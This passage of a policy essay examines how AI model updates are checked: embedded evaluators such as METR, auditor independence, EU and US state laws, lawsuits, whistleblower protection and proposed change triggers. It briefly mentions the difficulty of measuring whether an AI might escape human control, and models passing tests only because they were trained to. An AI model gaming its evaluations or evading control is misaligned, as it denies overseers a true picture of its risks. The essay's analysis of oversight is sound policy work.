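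OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what they had shared. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied. In their letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

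Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Both could be true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more guarded, and auditors depend on employees for everything that isn't in the files. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, with a quick way to settle unclear cases, would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

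### Evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, instead of having them visit for each test. These embedded evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

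Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and in October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR's November assessment shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto.

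The main advantage of embedded evaluators in checking updates is timing. They could read a launch approval the day staff wrote it and test a rejected candidate before the company deleted it. But six people can't follow every change at a company the size of Anthropic, so they would still have to check a sample.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, which are ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

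The comparison with banks is generous, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would have to do so publicly, and outsiders would draw their own conclusions. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, risk assessments and embedded evaluators. A law could give evaluators a right of access that a company can't withdraw, but it wouldn't by itself increase the number of qualified people or weaken the social ties.

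### Money, security and dependence

Anthropic pays for some of the scrutiny it receives. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in customers' confidence in the technology.

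Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Few companies develop frontier AI, so a specialist auditor would find that limit hard to meet. Even if nine developers paid equally, each would provide 11% of the auditor's fees. Companies can also look for a lenient auditor. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's policy proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this.

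Even evaluators with independent funding need a company's permission for inside access. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but this doesn't entitle it to see any company's logs. Evaluators that hope to be given access again have a reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. At that rate, an AAL-2 audit of each of GPT-4o's five updates would have cost at least $5 million. The updates came about ten weeks apart, so some audits would have finished after OpenAI had replaced the audited version. A permanent team that knows the company could review each update faster.

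Every auditor with access to secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

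Having auditors work on the company's premises and computers reduces this risk, but it could let the company watch the audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that keep the auditor from leaking secrets and the company from observing or influencing the tests. Until those exist, auditors could read confidential records on the company's machines and send their private prompts from their own machines.

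### Audits against weak standards

An audit can mislead people even if every statement in it is true. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public tends to think a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, although accountants promise much less. Developers have weakened several of their safety frameworks, so a report that a company "complied with its framework" may mean only that it met requirements that were easy to meet.

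Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on the available tests only because the company trained it to. An auditor who certified a company's claim about risk would give it authority that the evidence can't support.

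The objection is weaker for many questions about updates because they are factual. Records can show whether a developer ran a test before a launch, loosened a filter or released the version it had tested. Auditors could report these findings separately from their opinions about risk, and state the assurance level, what they left out and where the company refused access. Financial auditors may qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A report that the March update raised the rate of dangerous answers from 0.5% to 2% is more useful to a hospital than a certificate that the developer followed its policy.

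## What does the law require when a model is updated?

A hospital can require retesting in its contract with a developer, but most chatbot users don't have that bargaining power. A law can require developers to retest a changed system and publish the results. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but these laws leave developers a lot of freedom to decide which updates trigger the requirements.

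Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot's self-harm filter is blocking harmless conversations about grief. The developer relaxes the filter, a separate classifier, without changing the model's weights or announcing the change. More grieving users now get an answer, but so do some users in danger whom the old filter would have sent to a crisis line. The table shows the main rules that might apply.

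| Rule | Update that triggers a duty | What the developer must do | Who can check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (since August 2025) | A significant update | Reassess systemic risks and report to the AI Office | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A "substantially modified" model | Publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
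| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | The Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's safety act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor and the Attorney General | As in New York |
| US voluntary review (agreed in August 2026) | None reported | Nothing | Federal officials | None |

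### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't list the updates that require a new evaluation.

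The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. A significant update to an existing model also requires one, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at "trigger points", such as a fixed interval or a change in who can use the model. Developers choose these points but have to justify them.

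Signatories must also reassess their safety framework if they have good reason to think it no longer works, for instance because a safeguard has become "materially less effective" and a systemic risk has changed as a result. Every new version of the framework must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Signatories must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days.

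It is unclear whether the relaxed self-harm filter would trigger any of this. The chapter applies to models, not the systems built around them, but developers following it should still consider the surrounding software because it can affect how well safeguards work, so a filter change can matter. It is harder to say whether self-harm counts as a systemic risk. The Act's definition includes effects on public health that can spread at scale, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users might have to treat it as one. A smaller developer could reasonably decide otherwise, and no reassessment would follow unless the AI Office disagreed.

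Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold is mainly relevant to fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to the system around the model. Relaxing a filter, for example, requires almost no computing power, so it wouldn't reach the threshold.

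The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Office could also learn about the filter after a death, because a single death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to can count as a serious incident under the Act. However, reporting the death would not check the update that may have caused it.

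### California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one. Their reports must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test.

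The relaxed filter would almost certainly not trigger a report. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Separate suicides don't meet this definition, however many there are.

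SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised a filter on questions about biological weapons in its framework might violate the law by weakening that filter. METR describes such commitments as legally binding for this reason. But the requirement also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises to retest after every filter change can be fined for skipping a test, while one that promises to retest "as appropriate" is unlikely to be fined.

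Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. Developers can also change their plans, but they must publish any material modification and their reasons for it within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification" either. A developer could apparently drop a promise to retest, release the update and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

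Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the Attorney General's office would not comment on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers, but it doesn't have to consider whether they can verify that an update was too small to report.

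Another California law, SB 243, is more relevant to the self-harm filter. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to publish details of it. People injured by a violation can sue. If the filter was part of the protocol, relaxing the filter could violate the law. However, SB 243 doesn't require a new test after an update, and the developer might argue that a general-purpose assistant isn't a companion chatbot.

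### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, has the same trigger for updates and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, so the relaxed filter would again go unreported. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

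New York could still go further than California, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional publication requirements. The office might, for instance, require developers to log changes to filters that guard against catastrophic risks. But lawmakers lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also removed the original bill's requirement for third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

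Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require auditors to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

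An Illinois auditor could review the updates that a developer decided were not substantial and check whether it followed its own criteria, which no outsider can do now. But the auditor examines compliance with the act and the developer's framework, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". In the self-harm case, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance without looking at the filter.

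The state laws may not last in their present form. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The voluntary federal review

In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary review of new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the release version. The review reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition.

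None of the reported terms covers changes after release. A heavily retrained model might count as new and go through the review again, but the public can't tell because the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. The self-harm filter would almost certainly fall outside a national security review.

Critics with different views object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be arbitrary and burdensome. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework.

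### Lawsuits over safety claims

Consumer protection law could apply to the relaxed filter even though the frontier AI laws probably don't. A company generally breaks consumer protection law by making a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Suppose the developer's website still promises that the chatbot directs anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line. If the new filter often lets such messages through, a state attorney general could argue that the promise has become deceptive. Results from the same test run before and after the change would be strong evidence. The case would be much weaker if the website said only that the company "takes safety seriously", because courts often treat such phrases as too vague to mislead anyone.

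The penalties for misleading claims can be far larger than those for breaking a safety framework. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. Courts have discretion over both the number of violations and the amount of the penalty, so a developer can't easily predict the total.

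Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children. The complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped, or failed to discourage, users who were planning suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and hoped to develop industry-wide policies with the states. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

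Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal records. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side collects evidence, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question employees under oath. State attorneys general can often demand records even before they sue. In the self-harm case, they could ask for the old and new filter thresholds, the test results and the messages in which staff discussed the risk. An auditor with inside access would want many of the same records.

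But discovery is slow, and the public may never see the results. In the Raine case, the judge was still approving lead lawyers a year after the family sued. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets and users' conversations under seal, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the evidence. Discovery also can't produce records that never existed. The three state laws require developers to keep unredacted copies of certain documents for five years, but none requires them to keep a history of filter settings.

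### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a filter has changed. SB 53 forbids developers to punish "covered employees" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

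SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an engineer who objected to the relaxed self-harm filter, because the danger isn't catastrophic as the law defines it. California's general whistleblower law could help if the engineer reasonably believed that the company was deceiving customers or breaking another law. Illinois protects roughly the same group of AI employees as California. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

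SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator such as METR instead of a government agency can't count on the act's protection.

### A proposal for three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases like "material change" with triggers that depend on what changed and by how much. Each trigger would lead to a different duty.

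| Trigger | Example | Duty | Would the relaxed filter count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new dangerous ability, or a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test | Full re-evaluation | Only if the test results changed enough |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a set limit | Updated documentation | Perhaps, if the prompts included self-harm |
| Changed component | A new system prompt, filter, routing rule or tool | A logged disclosure within a fixed period | Yes |

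The component trigger would close the gap in existing laws. It would apply whether or not the developer considered the change important, and whether or not anyone could detect it from outside. But the system is only a proposal. The researchers call their numerical thresholds illustrative and expect companies and regulators to negotiate the final figures.

They also expect developers to object to the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The cost objection is strongest for the capability trigger, since a full re-evaluation takes experts' time as well as computing power. Even a simple check can need more than a thousand prompts to detect a small drop in safety. Logging a changed component takes much less work. If a developer made 200 changes a year and each entry took 15 minutes, logging them all would take about 50 hours. A public log might show attackers which filter had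 become weaker, but the developer could give sensitive entries to a regulator first and publish them later.

It is harder to stop a developer from tuning its model to the official test. Abraham and Bucknall don't expect changing the prompts or keeping them private to solve this problem completely.

A developer could also split a large change into small ones. Suppose an update requires a new evaluation only if it lowers the rate of safe answers by more than two percentage points, and five updates in a row each lower it by 1.5 points. The rate falls from 98% to 90.5%, so the chatbot fails almost five times as often, yet no update triggers an evaluation. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully evaluated instead of the one just before it. The second update would then trigger a new evaluation, because the total drop would be three points.

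### How the FDA handles planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for AI-enabled medical devices that change after approval. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

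A hypothetical example is a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version without asking the FDA again, as long as that version finds at least 92% of strokes in scans it hasn't seen before and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new review, because the device would have a new purpose. Other changes outside the plan need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

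The three-trigger proposal covers what a developer must do after a change, whereas under the FDA's system the test and the pass mark are set beforehand. Setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. A similar plan for the chatbot might let the developer adjust its self-harm filter as long as the filter missed no more than 6% of dangerous messages in a new test. A change that raised the miss rate from 5% to 6% could go ahead at once, but one that raised it to 10% would need a review.

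This approach doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose chatbots. A scan usually either shows a stroke or doesn't, but experts may disagree about whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe. A stroke detector also has one purpose, while a chatbot has so many that no plan could list all the changes worth testing. Most importantly, no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so there is nobody to approve the plan. A hospital could still include such a plan in its contract. If the hospital's chatbot counts as a medical device, the manufacturer would also need a fixed snapshot of the underlying model, because the developer could otherwise change the model behind an alias, and therefore the device, without the manufacturer's involvement.

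### The case against prescriptive rules

Detailed rules can go out of date. A test that a law prescribes in 2026 may not be very informative about a model released in 2028, but the developer would still have to run it, possibly instead of better ones. The EU's code allows for this by accepting other methods that achieve equal or better safety. SB 53 is similarly flexible because it relies on developers' own criteria, which they can revise without waiting for the legislature.

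Rules can also discourage useful changes. If loosening a filter leads to paperwork and a possible lawsuit, a developer may keep an overcautious filter that turns away grieving people. Fixed compliance costs are also harder for small companies to bear, although the state laws limit this problem by applying most of their duties only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

Anthropic has proposed a lighter rule that would require developers to publish a system card or similar document for each new model and whenever they add "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. This would spare developers from documenting every small edit, but it would not cover the relaxed filter, which adds no capability.

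These objections are stronger against rules on how to test than against rules on what to disclose. A rule could require developers to record which component changed, when, and whether the change made a safeguard stricter or looser. That rule wouldn't become obsolete with the next generation of models, and developers could still relax an overcautious filter. With one dated entry in a public log, researchers and hospitals would know when to rerun their own tests.
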